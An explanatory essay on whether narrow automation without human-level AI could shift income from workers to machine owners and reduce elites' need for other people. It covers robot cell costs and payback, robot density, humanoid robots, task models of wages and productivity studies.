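# Automated production without human-level AI: robots, the division of income, and elites who need fewer people

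## What the claim is and the economics it rests on

Automation is the use of machines and software for work that people used to do. Spinning machines displaced artisans in the Industrial Revolution, tractors displaced farm hands in the twentieth century, and factories had five million industrial robots at work in 2025 (International Federation of Robotics, *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, 2026). Workers have benefited from automation over the long run. According to a figure cited in *Robots, Growth, and Inequality* (Berg, Buffie and Zanna, 2016), the average American worker in 2015 could earn in about 17 weeks what the average worker in 1915 earned in a year.

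One line of argument holds that wages may stop keeping up with output, and that this could happen without any machine that thinks as broadly as a person. The argument has four links:

1. Machines that each do a few particular tasks raise output while employing fewer people.
2. A growing part of the income goes to the owners of the machines and a shrinking part to workers.
3. Ownership of the machines concentrates in fewer hands.
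4. The owners come to need other people less, until a wealthy group could live largely apart from everyone else.

The links come from writers who assumed different conditions. The British economist Meade (1964), in *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property*, imagined a country so overpopulated that one more worker adds nothing to output. To maximise national income, such a country should let employers have labour for free, but all of that income would then go to property owners. Crowding makes labour worthless in Meade's case, though Meade remarks in the preface that automation was making the subject more important. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, build a theory in which automation raises the return on wealth, so that people who already own assets gain while wages can stagnate. For the last link, Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*,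 argues that governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and that full automation would end that need. Binder assumes AI that can do all human cognitive work, which neither Meade's case nor the theory of Moll and colleagues requires.

Each step in the argument can fail even if the others hold. Machines may cost so much that replacing workers saves nothing. Output may rise while new kinds of jobs keep workers' share of income unchanged. Machine owners may receive a larger share of income, but those owners may be millions of households investing through pension funds. A few families could own nearly every factory and still depend on other people to repair the machines, staff hospitals and provide security.

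The links also depend on each other. Trammell observes in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that two private firms produce 60 to 80 percent of America's carrots, which has very little effect on income inequality because carrots bring in so little of the country's income. Concentrated ownership of machines makes incomes much more unequal only if machines bring in a large part of all income. Trammell concedes that it could still bring political and military power if that part were small, which is one reason to consider power separately from income.

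### Narrow automation and human-level AI

Human-level AI means AI that can do any work a person can, at a competitive cost. Binder uses nearly the same definition for the more common term "artificial general intelligence". Narrow automation means machines and software that do particular production tasks but lack a person's general abilities.

AI in late 2026 already does much demanding cognitive work. Binder cites original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics, and researchers at the leading AI companies who have largely stopped writing their own code. Physical automation lags well behind. Asking what narrow automation could do alone helps identify the minimum that the four links require, and doesn't imply that AI will stall.

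A production task such as welding may need little intelligence. Since the 1980s, robots have taken over welding, machining, painting and assembling jobs in manufacturing, as Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) note in *Automation and New Tasks*. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. Binder writes that they could not see or think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance, at great cost. Carmakers can bear that cost because their robots weld the same seam in the same place thousands of times. The question for narrow automation is how much of physical production is this repetitive.

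The answer depends partly on how people arrange the work. Meade describes the sugar trade of Mauritius around 1960, when workers bagged sugar at the factory and carried the bags by hand onto a ship, where others emptied them into the hold. Under the alternative, bulk handling, the factory would automatically load loose sugar into special road containers, which would empty into silos on the quay, and the silos would empty into the ship. With no bags, no machine would have to recognise one or pick it up. Meade adds that the choice between the two methods depended on wages relative to the cost of the equipment. A task that is easy to automate can therefore stay with people for decades because wages are low.

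Plenty of work is still hard to automate this way. *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) lists abilities that a general-purpose robot would need and that current robots mostly lack. A human hand has about two dozen ways to bend and some 17,000 touch sensors, and no robot hand yet matches its combination of flexibility, sensitivity, strength and durability. Robots also have to cope with floppy materials, cluttered scenes and surprises such as a stuck bolt. *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era*, from The Information, reports that AI-powered robots still struggle to untangle cables or chop vegetables. A shortage of training data is a large part of the problem. *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg, who puts the shortfall at 100,000 years, the time a person would need to read all the text used to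 train large language models. People in warehouses in China and the United States are paid to generate robot data, but eight hours of their work yields only eight hours of data.

Whether machines can do all tasks or only most of them matters a great deal to the four links. Binder considers an economy in which people must still do one task in twenty. Workers displaced from the other nineteen could move to the remaining one, so production could grow twenty-fold before it ran short of labour. Binder offers this as a reason to expect very fast growth even with gaps in automation, and the arithmetic works if the displaced workers can learn the remaining task. But every worker would then have a job that the owners cannot do without, so narrow automation could make output enormous and still leave the owners as dependent on other people as before.

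### One factory, before and after

Take a factory where 100 workers make 1,000 units a day. The owner installs more machines, and afterwards 20 workers make 1,500 units a day.

Output is the quantity of goods and services that a factory or an economy produces. For questions about income, economists usually count value added, which is sales minus the cost of bought-in materials, energy and services. If a factory earns $10 per unit after those costs and raises its output from 1,000 to 1,500 units a day, its value added rises from $10,000 to $15,000 a day, provided the price holds.

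Output per worker rises from 10 units to 75, a factor of 7.5. Strictly, labour productivity is output per hour worked. If everyone works an eight-hour day, it rises by the same factor, from 1.25 units an hour to 9.375. If the remaining 20 people instead work ten-hour shifts, they make 7.5 units an hour, and labour productivity rises only six-fold.

Neither number counts the machines. Capital is everything productive that someone owns, other than labour. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in its handbook chapter *Office of Productivity and Technology*, counts equipment, buildings, inventories, land, software and the results of research. It leaves out financial assets such as shares, which are claims on capital. Total factor productivity is output per unit of all inputs combined, both labour and capital. It rises when a factory gets more from the same inputs, for example through better technology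 or management. A factory can greatly raise its labour productivity without raising its total factor productivity at all.

Suppose each of the original 100 workers earns $60 a day, or $6,000 in all, and the original machines and buildings cost $4,000 a day to use, so inputs cost $10,000 a day in total. After the change, the 20 remaining workers cost $1,200 a day at the old wage. The change in total factor productivity then depends on how much machinery replaced the other 80. The table values all inputs at their old prices, a simplified version of what statisticians do.

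| Machines and buildings, per day | All inputs, per day | Cost per unit | Total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8,800 | $10,000 | $6.67 | up 50% |
| $13,800 | $15,000 | $10.00 | unchanged |
| $16,800 | $18,000 | $12.00 | down 17% |

Output per worker is 75 units in every row. The Bureau of Labor Statistics breaks growth in labour productivity into growth in total factor productivity, growth in capital per hour worked, and improvement in workers' skills. When the machines cost $13,800 a day, the whole gain in labour productivity comes from giving each worker far more equipment. No owner would choose the $16,800 machines at these prices, because costs would exceed sales, but an owner might if wages rose sharply or a government subsidised the equipment.

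Wages are just as undetermined. The 20 people who stay may be technicians with scarce skills who can ask for a raise, or they may be the same people as before, now competing with 80 former colleagues who are looking for work nearby. If every competitor can buy the cheapest machines in the table, competition may push the product's price down to $6.67, and buyers would then receive the whole saving. Workers elsewhere who buy the product would be better off even though their pay hasn't risen.

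The labour share is the part of income or output that employers pay to workers as wages and benefits. The capital share is the part that goes to owners as profit, interest and rent, and in developed countries it has historically moved between 20 and 40 percent, according to Trammell. For a single factory,

labour share = pay per worker ÷ (price per unit × output per worker).

Before the change, labor's share is $60 ÷ $100, or 60 percent. Afterwards, with pay and price unchanged, it is $60 ÷ $750, or 8 percent. If competition lowers the price to $6.67, it is 12 percent. To keep it at 60 percent with the price at $10, the owner would have to pay each remaining worker $450 a day. So the share falls unless pay, measured in units of the product, rises as fast as output per worker. That condition is hard to meet here, but output figures alone are not enough to rule it out.

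A fall in the labour share at one factory does not determine the share across the economy, which also depends on where the 80 displaced people go. Acemoglu and Restrepo describe how the labour share in American agriculture dropped from 33 to 17 percent between about 1850 and 1870 as farming mechanised. Work moved into industry, where the labour share was higher and rose from 47 percent in 1850 to 55 percent by 1890, and total demand for labour increased.

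### How easily machines replace workers

Most forecasts about the labour share depend on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how far firms shift from workers to machines when machines become relatively cheaper. Suppose the cost of using a machine falls by 10 percent relative to the wage. With an elasticity of 0.5, firms use about 5 percent more machines per worker. Since each machine costs 10 percent less, spending on machines falls relative to spending on wages, and the labour share rises. With an elasticity of 1.5, firms use about 15 percent more machines per worker, and the capital share rises. With an elasticity of exactly one, the two effects cancel and the shares stay the same.

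Trammell explains the low-elasticity case with hammers. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as owners accumulate hammers, each hammer earns less and each pair of hands earns more. If economies work this way, capital accumulation is self-correcting and the second link fails. Mullin (2019) reports in *Too Much Capital, or Too Little?* that most mainstream economists think substitutability is low, and Trammell cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that supports their view for the United States. The best-known dissent, by Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, puts the elasticity at about 1.25, which Equitable Growth's *Technology and the decline in the U.S. labor share of income* describes as high compared with earlier estimates. Mullin also quotes the economist Bart Hobijn, who calls the elasticity "notoriously difficult to estimate".

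A low elasticity offers limited reassurance because it describes what happens when firms get more or cheaper machines for jobs that machines already do, while automation gives machines new jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo model production as a range of tasks, some done by people and some by capital, and show that automating a task lowers the industry's labour share whatever the elasticity is. With an elasticity of one, the labour share equals the fraction of tasks that people do. If the toy factory's work is divided into 25 tasks of equal cost and people do 15, the labour share is 60 percent. Automating 12 of those 15 lowers it to 12 percent, the same figure as in the factory with the cheapest machines and the lower price.

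In their model, the opposing force is the invention of new tasks that people do better than machines, which always raises the labour share. They also find that modest inventions can hurt workers more than brilliant ones, because automation creates demand for labour elsewhere in proportion to the cost it saves. What they call "so-so technologies" displace people while saving very little. The toy factory with $13,800 of machines is an extreme example, because 80 people lose their jobs and the product gets no cheaper.

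Berg and colleagues show that the conclusion depends on the kind of machine one assumes. They treat robots as a special form of capital that adds to the supply of labour. When robots are almost perfect substitutes for people, which is close to assuming human-level AI, output per person grows while wages fall in absolute terms, and in the limit labour's share of income goes to zero. When robots are close but imperfect substitutes and improve quickly, wages fall at first and later rise above their old level. In the baseline version, the recovery takes 20 years and the capital share stays permanently higher. In the benchmark model of *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?* (2018), wages also recover eventually, but that "can easily take generations".

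In a third variant, the one closest to narrow automation, robots can replace about half the workforce and make the other half more productive. Over 50 years the real wage of the replaceable half falls by 40 percent and its share of national income drops from 35 to 11 percent, while the other workers' pay rises. These results follow from the model's assumptions, as Berg and colleagues say, and they depend heavily on the assumption that half of all workers are replaceable. Still, the model gives reason to think that owners' share of income could rise a long way with machines well short of human-level AI, although everyone's wages would collapse only with the stronger machines.

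Berg and colleagues use the same model to answer the common objection that automation must stall because workers without wages cannot buy the products. They reply that the owners buy the output, at first mostly new machines and later also goods for their own consumption. But their model assumes that all output finds a buyer, and they list weak demand among the problems they left out.

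## How a factory produces more with fewer people

A factory that goes from 100 workers to 20 usually does so by installing one robot cell at a time. A robot cell is a guarded area containing one or more robot arms that carry out a stage of production, and the feeders, sensors, grippers and control computers the arms need.

### Inside a robot cell

Suppose a cell takes rough metal castings, loads them one at a time into a drilling machine and passes on the drilled parts. The work has six stages:

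1. Feeding. The castings have to reach the arm in a predictable position. A worker may lay them in trays with shaped pockets, or a vibrating bowl may shake smaller parts into line. If the castings arrive jumbled in a bin, the cell needs a camera and software that can find one casting and a place to grip it.
2. Sensing. A switch or camera confirms that a casting is there and measures how far it lies from its expected position.
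3. Motion. The arm picks up the casting and loads it into the drilling machine. It follows a path that an engineer programmed, shifted by the measured error, or movements that a trained model computes from camera images.
4. Inspection. A probe or camera checks the size and position of the hole, and the arm drops bad parts into a reject bin.
5. Transport. A conveyor or a wheeled robot takes the good parts to the next cell.
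6. Fault recovery. Sooner or later the gripper drops a casting, or metal shavings keep one from sitting flat. The control program can try again or throw the part away. If it has no routine for the fault, the cell stops and calls a person.

The number of people the cell needs depends largely on the last stage. Suppose the cell handles one casting a minute, day and night, and each of the first five stages works 999 times out of 1,000. Something goes wrong about seven times a day. If the control program clears nine out of ten faults by itself, a person has to step in less than once a day on average. Without automatic recovery, reducing faults to an average of one every 30 days would require each stage to fail only about once in 216,000 tries.

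A worker who used to load one machine by hand can look after several cells like this. If one attendant covers four cells and each cell runs at the old pace, output per hour worked quadruples. Running the cells at night as well raises total output without speeding up any machine.

### Fixed machines, programmed robots and learned control

Fixed automation is machinery built for one product, such as a bottling line or an oven that solders every component on a circuit board at once. It is fast and cheap per unit, but it can handle very little variation. If the bottle changes shape, someone has to refit the line.

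A programmable robot can switch products when an engineer gives it a new program. With a camera, it can also handle a part that lies slightly askew. But a part with a different shape usually needs a new gripper, new fixtures to hold it, and more testing, so most factories get less flexibility than the word "programmable" suggests.

With learned control, engineers train a model on recordings of people doing a task, or let it improve by trial and error. The model can then handle variation similar to its training data, such as a towel crumpled in a new way. Binder notes that today's systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. These systems are still narrow automation. Nobody can list in advance the situations in which learned control will fail, which matters more when a robot is working on a gearbox than when it is folding a towel. *Robotic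 Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026), a survey of learned control, finds that high system costs and a lack of common standards for fitting research components into industrial systems also hold back adoption.

Robot sales by task show where robot arms are already worth buying. The Japan Robot Association's shipment statistics (*マニピュレータ、ロボット統計 受注・生産・出荷（用途別）実績*) cover 50,403 robots that its members shipped between July and September 2026. About 24 percent were for moving materials, 17 percent for welding and 10 percent for loading and unloading machines. Only 50 robots were for driving screws and two for soldering. Fixed machines also do a lot of both jobs, so people don't do all the rest by hand, and some of the 5,763 robots in the "general assembly" category may drive screws too.

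### What one cell costs and saves

According to I-Connect007, North American companies ordered 17,995 robots worth $1.166 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $65,000 per robot. The average was about $61,000 in 2025, based on the order totals in RoboticsTomorrow's *Robot Orders Grow 6.6% in 2025* (2026), so robots there are not getting cheaper, although buyers may be choosing larger ones.

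A factory that buys a robot must also pay for integration, which means designing the cell, making the grippers and fixtures, installing guards, programming and testing. An industry interviewee in *The State of Industrial Robotics* (2020) said integration costs four to five times as much as the robot. *Enabling Digitalization in Modular Robotic Systems Integration* (2024) gives the same range, but only as what integration "sometimes" costs. The consultancy Thunder Said Energy collected more than 20 case studies and found that deploying a robot cost $130,000 on average, about twice the price of the average North American robot. Costs are probably near the low figure for simple jobs such as stacking boxes on pallets, and near the high one for complicated assembly.

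The example below therefore has two versions of the cell. The robot costs $65,000 in both. Integration adds $65,000 in the cheap version, for a total of $130,000, and $260,000 in the expensive one, for a total of $325,000.

The robot does the work of one person per shift, at the same pace. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026) puts the cost of an American production worker at $37.37 per hour worked, including benefits, or $74,740 for a year of 2,000 hours. An attendant still spends a quarter of each shift filling trays and clearing jams, so the owner saves three quarters of that cost. Yearly maintenance costs 10 percent of the robot's price on one shift, 15 percent on two and 20 percent on three. *CostNav* (2025) gives that range for service robots, so it is only a rough guide for factory arms.

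| Shifts, five days a week | Saving per year | Payback, $130,000 cell | Payback, $325,000 cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $49,600 | 2.6 years | 6.6 years |
| Two | $102,400 | 1.3 years | 3.2 years |
| Three | $155,200 | 10 months | 2.1 years |

Thunder Said Energy's average payback of 1.5 years falls between the payback times for the cheap cell when it runs one shift and when it runs two. The true average may well be longer, because companies have more reason to publicise a cell that worked than one they scrapped.

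Spread over five years, the expensive cell costs about $36 per hour on one shift, before paying the attendant. That is almost exactly what the worker costs. On three shifts it costs $13. The consultancy BCG estimated in 2015 that a welding robot cost about $8 an hour over five years and a human welder $25. Automation therefore pays off sooner in factories that already run day and night and in countries with high wages. If labour cost $10 an hour, the expensive cell would take about 38 years to pay for itself on one shift.

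Frequent product changes can also make a cell lose money. If the product changes every year and each change costs a quarter of the original integration, the owner of the expensive cell pays $65,000 a year and saves only $49,600 on one shift. This problem is worst for small firms, which tend to make many products in small batches. *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a collection of symposium papers, reports 26.1 robots per 1,000 employees in large-scale production, mainly car making, and 0.6 in small and medium-sized firms.

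### Why Binder's robot pays back in six weeks

Binder considers a $30,000 robot that replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour. The robot saves its own price in 1,000 hours of work, or about six weeks if it runs around the clock.

Changing Binder's assumptions one after another shows where the gap comes from. A $65,000 robot would pay for itself in 13 weeks. Adding $260,000 for integration raises that to 64 weeks. The higher American labour cost shortens it to 52, but stopping at weekends and for two weeks a year lengthens it to 75. Including the cost of the attendant and maintenance brings it to 109 weeks, the 2.1 years in the table. On a single shift, it would take 341 weeks.

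Among the three-shift assumptions, the cost of integration makes the largest difference, and Binder removes it by assuming human-level AI. An owner could then explain a task to the robot as to a skilled employee and let it work out the details. With narrow automation, the owner has to pay engineers to work out those details for every cell. The six-week figure therefore doesn't apply to narrow automation, but a payback of one to three years is still short enough for many owners to buy.

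Learned control may close some of the gap. *Models Matter* (2026), a paper on tasks in which a robot has to work in physical contact with parts, puts the cost of its system at about $60,000 without custom cell integration. At that price, with the other assumptions unchanged, the system would pay for itself in 1.2 years on one shift. That assumes the robot works as fast as a person and needs no more attention than a conventional cell, neither of which has yet been shown for a laboratory system on a production line.

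### How many robots there are

The International Federation of Robotics reported in September 2026 that the world's stock of industrial robots stood at five million, 9 percent more than a year earlier and more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 robots in 2025. China installed 354,000 of them, or 59 percent, followed by the United States with almost 38,500 and Japan with about 36,200. The federation expects annual installations to reach 806,000 in 2029. Its forecasts call for more caution than its counts because it represents robot makers, among others (Popa 2026, *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*), and its president also works for a robotics company.

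Robot density is the number of robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, which adjusts for the size of a country's industry. The 2025 figures below are the federation's, as reported in Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur* and Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026).

| Country | Robots per 10,000 employees | Employees per robot |
|---|---|---|
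| South Korea | 1,066 | 9 |
| Singapore | 873 | 11 |
| Germany | 469 | 21 |
| Japan | 452 | 22 |
| Sweden | 392 | 26 |
| United States | 323 | 31 |
| China | 193 | 52 |
| Mexico | 64 | 156 |
| World | 152 | 66 |

Even in South Korea, then, manufacturers employ nine people for every robot.

These numbers depend heavily on how statisticians count employees. IFR (2025) first gave China a density of 567 for 2024, ahead of Germany and Japan. *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia, and Americas*, also from IFR, lowered this to 166 because China's statistics bureau had issued new employment data. The world average for 2024 was revised from 177 to 132. South Korea's density also fell, from 1,220 in 2024 to 1,066 in 2025, although its factories installed 30,000 robots that year, so a change in the data seems more likely than a mass scrapping of machines. China's growth is less doubtful. Its density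 rose by 147 percent between 2020 and 2025, and Jeff Burnstein, president of the American trade group Association for Advancing Automation, told The Robot Report that at this pace China is likely to gain quickly on the countries ahead of it.

Density also leaves out fixed automation. A bottling plant may have hardly any robots and hardly any workers either.

### Factories that run in the dark

A lights-out factory is a plant, or part of one, that runs for long periods with nobody on the production floor. The usual example is a plant near Mount Fuji owned by FANUC, a Japanese robot maker. In 2003 the magazine Business 2.0 reported that robots there built about 50 robots a day and could run for up to 30 days without supervision. Both figures appear to come from the company. Even when the robots run unsupervised, people have to keep the plant supplied with parts and repair what breaks. FANUC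 also has an unusual advantage, because it designs both the robots that do the assembly and the ones they assemble, and can therefore shape each part for a robot's gripper.

In 2012, John Markoff reported in The New York Times on a Philips plant in Drachten, in the Netherlands, that makes electric shavers. It was one of the most automated plants of its time, with 128 robot arms working three shifts a day, every day of the year. One arm put three bends in a pair of connector wires and slid them into tiny holes. Several dozen people still worked each shift, about a tenth as many as at the company's plant in Zhuhai, China. Markoff's account may be a better guide to what narrow automation does than the FANUC story, because he counted the people as well as the robots.

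The phone maker Xiaomi opened a plant in the Changping district of Beijing in 2024. The company says the plant runs around the clock, automates all "key processes", can make 10 million phones a year and finishes one every six seconds. But one phone every six seconds, without a pause, comes to about 5.3 million a year, so the six seconds may describe only part of the plant. The term "key processes" also leaves unclear how many people work on the other processes, so Xiaomi's figures are a better guide to its goals than to how many hours of human work go into a phone.

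### Humanoid robots

Most workplaces suit the human body, so a robot with a similar shape might take over a job without anyone rebuilding the workstation, which would save much of the integration cost. These robots are also getting cheap. Binder gives a price of around $13,500 for a child-sized model from the Chinese company Unitree and a reported target of $20,000 for Tesla's full-size Optimus.

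Manufacturers shipped more than 16,000 humanoid robots worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Factories installed an average of about 150,000 ordinary industrial robots per quarter in 2025, so humanoids are no longer a negligible part of robot production. But laboratories, universities and entertainment companies also buy humanoids, so fewer are doing productive factory work than were shipped.

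The factory tasks are simple so far. At a BMW plant in South Carolina, robots from the American company Figure spent much of 2025 taking sheet-metal parts from racks and placing them for welding. Figure reported that they loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours of running time, an average of about 50 seconds per part. The Chinese company UBTech told the Financial Times in early 2026 that its Walker S2 robot was 30 to 50 percent as productive as a person, and only at certain tasks such as stacking boxes and checking quality. Both companies were reporting on their own products, though UBTech had little reason to understate its robot's productivity.

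Low speed alone wouldn't make such robots a bad purchase. At 40 percent of human productivity, Binder's $30,000 robot would pay for itself in 15 weeks instead of six. But a robot saves no labour if a technician has to stand beside it, and a slow robot on a fixed-pace assembly line delays everyone after it. Burnstein told the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026 that humanoids were attracting a lot of capital but that large-scale use would take time. A summary of the speech in Wallstreetcn's *美国自动化促进协会主席谈北美机器人趋势* lists reliability, safety, cost, return on investment and user acceptance as the remaining hurdles.

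### Work that still needs people

Researchers disagree about whether the main obstacle is robots' hands or the control of them. Newman puts much of the difficulty in the hand. Binder answers that people have used remote-controlled manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and that amputees have farmed and welded with a prosthesis made of two rigid fingers on a cable. If people can do skilled work with such crude tools, then what robots lack is control. This is good evidence that the work is possible, but weaker evidence that it would be cheap, because, as Binder also says, remote control was worthwhile only where a person could not be present.

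Sewing garments is hard to automate because cloth changes shape whenever something touches it. To sew a sleeve, a worker lines up two limp edges and keeps correcting them as they move under the needle. Popa reports that textile makers in China installed 92 percent fewer robots in 2025 than the year before, while the country's carmakers installed 38 percent more. One bad year in a small market is weak evidence, but it gives no sign of a breakthrough. Robots have begun to do easier tasks with soft materials. The laundry-folding systems are one example. Another, described by Thunder Said Energy, is an industrial robot that ties ribbons and bows around chocolate boxes, which workers had been doing 1,000 times per ten-hour shift. That task is much easier to automate because the ribbon and the box are always the same.

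Wiring poses a similar problem because a long cable can lie in countless positions and may snag on its way to the connector. The Drachten robots handled short, stiff wires of a fixed length, but a car's wiring is far harder because it has many branches that workers thread through the body. Engineers can sometimes avoid the task by replacing loose cables with circuit boards or rigid connectors, much as bulk handling removed the bags from the Mauritian sugar trade.

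Automation is advancing faster in changeovers, the work of preparing a line for a new product. *A reconfigurable robot workcell for quick set-up of assembly processes* (2020) describes a cell for small batches, with hardware that can be rearranged and arms that learn assembly skills from human demonstrations. The International Federation of Robotics says that easier programming and integration are now lowering deployment costs and bringing in new kinds of customers. But an interviewee in *The State of Industrial Robotics* doubted that easier programming would necessarily shorten integration in industries such as car making, where a cell also has to be extremely robust.

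On a construction site, the product stays in place and the workers move around it, over uneven ground and in changing weather. Even in a factory, a small change can disrupt a robot project. *Enabling Digitalization in Modular Robotic Systems Integration* describes an integrator who had to change a finished design because a pole now blocked the robot's path. Building sites change like that every day. Builders can avoid part of the problem by making wall panels or whole rooms indoors, where the work is more repetitive, but someone still has to prepare the ground and join the pieces.

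Repair has probably been automated least. A repairer has to work out what is wrong, often reach into a cramped space, and then deal with a rusted bolt or a part fitted wrongly years ago. Few faults are similar enough to justify a dedicated robot cell. Software can warn that a bearing is wearing out, but a person usually replaces it. More machines also mean more repairs, and repair workers are expensive. American employers pay $49.53 an hour for installation, maintenance and repair workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, a third more than for production workers.

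## What robots do to productivity, jobs and wages

When a robot cell takes over loading a drilling machine, the owner saves money and some workers lose that job. Whether workers as a group earn more or less depends on how far prices fall, what customers do with the money they save, and what other work employers need people for. Economists have a model that separates these effects, and since the mid-2010s they have tried to measure them with data on industrial robots.

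### The task model

Acemoglu and Restrepo model production as a set of tasks, some done by people and others by capital, and distinguish three effects of automation on the demand for workers. The displacement effect is the fall in demand when machines take over tasks that people did. The productivity effect arises because automation makes a task cheaper, which lowers the price of the product. Customers then buy more of it or spend the savings on other things, which raises demand for people in the tasks they still do. The reinstatement effect is the demand created by new tasks for people, such as designing grippers or programming robots.

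When machines take over tasks from people, total factor productivity rises by roughly those tasks' share of all costs in the economy multiplied by the proportional cost saving on them. For example, if the tasks make up 5 percent of all costs and machines do them 30 percent more cheaply, productivity rises by about 0.05 × 0.30, or 1.5 percent.

This one-time gain raises output by 1.5 percent, and growth then returns to its old rate. To add another 1.5 percent every year, firms would have to automate tasks that make up a further 5 percent of costs each year and save just as much on them.

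A 30 percent saving from replacing a worker with a robot is realistic. Over five years, the $325,000 cell from the previous section costs about $28 an hour on two shifts and $22 on three, including maintenance and the attendant. The worker it replaces costs $37.37 an hour, so the saving is 25 percent on two shifts and 40 percent on three. On a single shift the cell costs $45 an hour, so the owner would lose money by replacing the worker.

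The rule gives an accurate answer only if the two numbers that go into it are accurate. In 2024, Acemoglu used this kind of calculation to predict that AI would add less than 0.53 percent to total factor productivity over ten years (cited in Schneider 2025, *Do robots boost productivity*). AI can do far more tasks in late 2026 than it could then, so the share of costs in that calculation is probably out of date.

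### When wages fall

Average pay equals output per worker multiplied by the labour share. Average pay therefore falls when automation cuts the labour share by a larger proportion than it raises output per worker.

In an economy where people do 60 percent of the tasks, measured by cost, the same example leaves them with 55 percent after machines take over 5 percentage points. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one, the labour share also drops from 60 to 55 percent, a fall of about 8 percent. Output rises by only about 1.5 percent, so the average wage falls by about 7 percent. Output would have to rise by 9 percent to keep wages from falling, which would require machines that do the tasks for less than about a fifth of what people cost.

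That calculation assumes a fixed amount of capital, so capital for the new machines has to come from other uses. If savers finance all the extra machines that firms want without asking for a higher return, competition eventually passes the whole cost saving on to workers, raising the average wage to almost 3 percent above its starting level. In the theory of Moll and colleagues, savers demand a higher return, so owners of capital keep part of the gain. Much of the disagreement about automation and wages is therefore about how readily people save.

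Automation might even shrink the capital stock. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) models an economy in which automation also makes older equipment obsolete. In the pessimistic scenario, capital loses its value about three times as fast as before, and households end up consuming less than they would without automation. With larger productivity gains, less obsolescence and broader ownership, the same model gives higher output and consumption. Bayraktar chose the pessimistic numbers as a stress test, so they show that this outcome is possible but don't measure how likely it is.

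New tasks for workers can also restore wages if they arrive fast enough. Acemoglu and Restrepo concluded in 2019 that automation had displaced American workers faster over the previous three decades, especially in manufacturing, while the creation of new tasks for them and productivity growth had both slowed.

A so-so technology that does tasks only 2 percent more cheaply displaces as many people as a machine that does the same tasks 30 percent more cheaply, but under the cost-saving rule it raises productivity by 0.1 percent instead of 1.5 percent. Supermarket self-checkouts are probably close to the first case. The shop pays fewer cashiers, but customers do much of the scanning, so the total amount of work barely falls.

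### When factories are a small part of the economy

Manufacturing accounts for about a tenth of American output. By the cost-saving rule, robots that cut the cost of making every factory product by 30 percent would give the country a one-time gain of about 3 percent in total factor productivity. In China and South Korea, where manufacturing is about a quarter of the economy, the gain from the same saving would be around 7.5 percent.

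Further gains get smaller because of the Baumol effect. When goods become cheaper, people spend more on services such as nursing, child care and haircuts instead of buying proportionally more goods. These services take about as many hours of work as before, and employers have to offer pay that competes with other jobs, so the services become more expensive relative to goods. The sector where productivity grows fastest then makes up less and less of total spending.

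Imagine an economy of 100 workers, with 10 in factories and 90 in services, where people always consume goods and services in the same proportions. If factory productivity doubles, some factory workers can move to services, and the output of both sectors can rise by 5.3 percent. A second doubling adds 2.7 percent and a third only 1.4. Even if goods took no labour to make, total output would be only 11 percent above its starting level.

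Narrow automation that stays inside factories can therefore transform manufacturing but add little to a rich country's total output. So-so machines add even less, because they save little on the small part of costs that they affect. The Baumol effect mostly helps workers, since spending keeps moving towards work that needs people. It would stop protecting them if machines could also do nursing and child care, as human-level AI with capable robot bodies could.

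### Robots and output per hour

*Robots at work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018) gives the best-known estimate of how much robots add to productivity. It used data on 14 industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007 to test whether output per hour grew faster where firms added more robots. A simple comparison could mislead, because a booming industry has more money to spend on robots. Graetz and Michaels therefore also measured how replaceable each industry's workers were, using the share of its working hours in 1980 that were in occupations robots could later take over. According to IZA's *Robots at work boosting productivity without killing jobs*, this index strongly predicted which industries would add robots. It had no significant relationship with productivity growth before the robots arrived, which suggests that industries with more replaceable workers weren't already growing faster.

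Graetz and Michaels found that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to the growth of labour productivity. According to Schneider, this means labour productivity would have been 5.1 percent lower without them. Robots also raised total factor productivity and lowered prices. Graetz and Michaels found no significant fall in total employment, although low-skilled workers' share of it declined.

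The estimate looks high compared with what a single robot saves. In an American economy of about $31 trillion, 0.36 percent is $112 billion a year. If each new robot saved $155,200 a year, like the three-shift cell in the previous section, American factories would have to install about 720,000 robots a year to save that much. They installed 38,500 in 2025, and the whole world installed just over 600,000. The comparison is rough, because some of the 17 countries use many more robots per worker than the United States, and robots can also raise output or reduce defects. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that the industries buying robots were also improving in other ways.

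Later studies have found smaller effects. Schneider describes a replication by Bekhtiar and colleagues that kept only manufacturing and mining, the industries that use robots in significant numbers. The effect on labour productivity was half as large, and the effect on prices was no longer statistically significant. Almeida and Sequeira extended the data to 2017 and found that the gains had shrunk markedly after 2008. Capello and colleagues found no effect on labour productivity in 260 European regions between 2013 and 2017. They attribute this mainly to workers moving from manufacturing to less productive sectors, which kept a region's average productivity from rising even where its factories improved.

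China installs more than half of the world's new robots. Several of the Chinese studies in Schneider's collection report that robots raise productivity. Du and Lin found that total factor productivity first falls as robots spread and later rises, perhaps because firms have to retrain people and reorganise production before they benefit from robots. These results don't show what happened to Chinese workers' jobs and pay. Evidence on poorer countries in general is conflicting. Fu and colleagues found productivity gains only in industrialised countries, while Eder and colleagues found larger gains in emerging ones.

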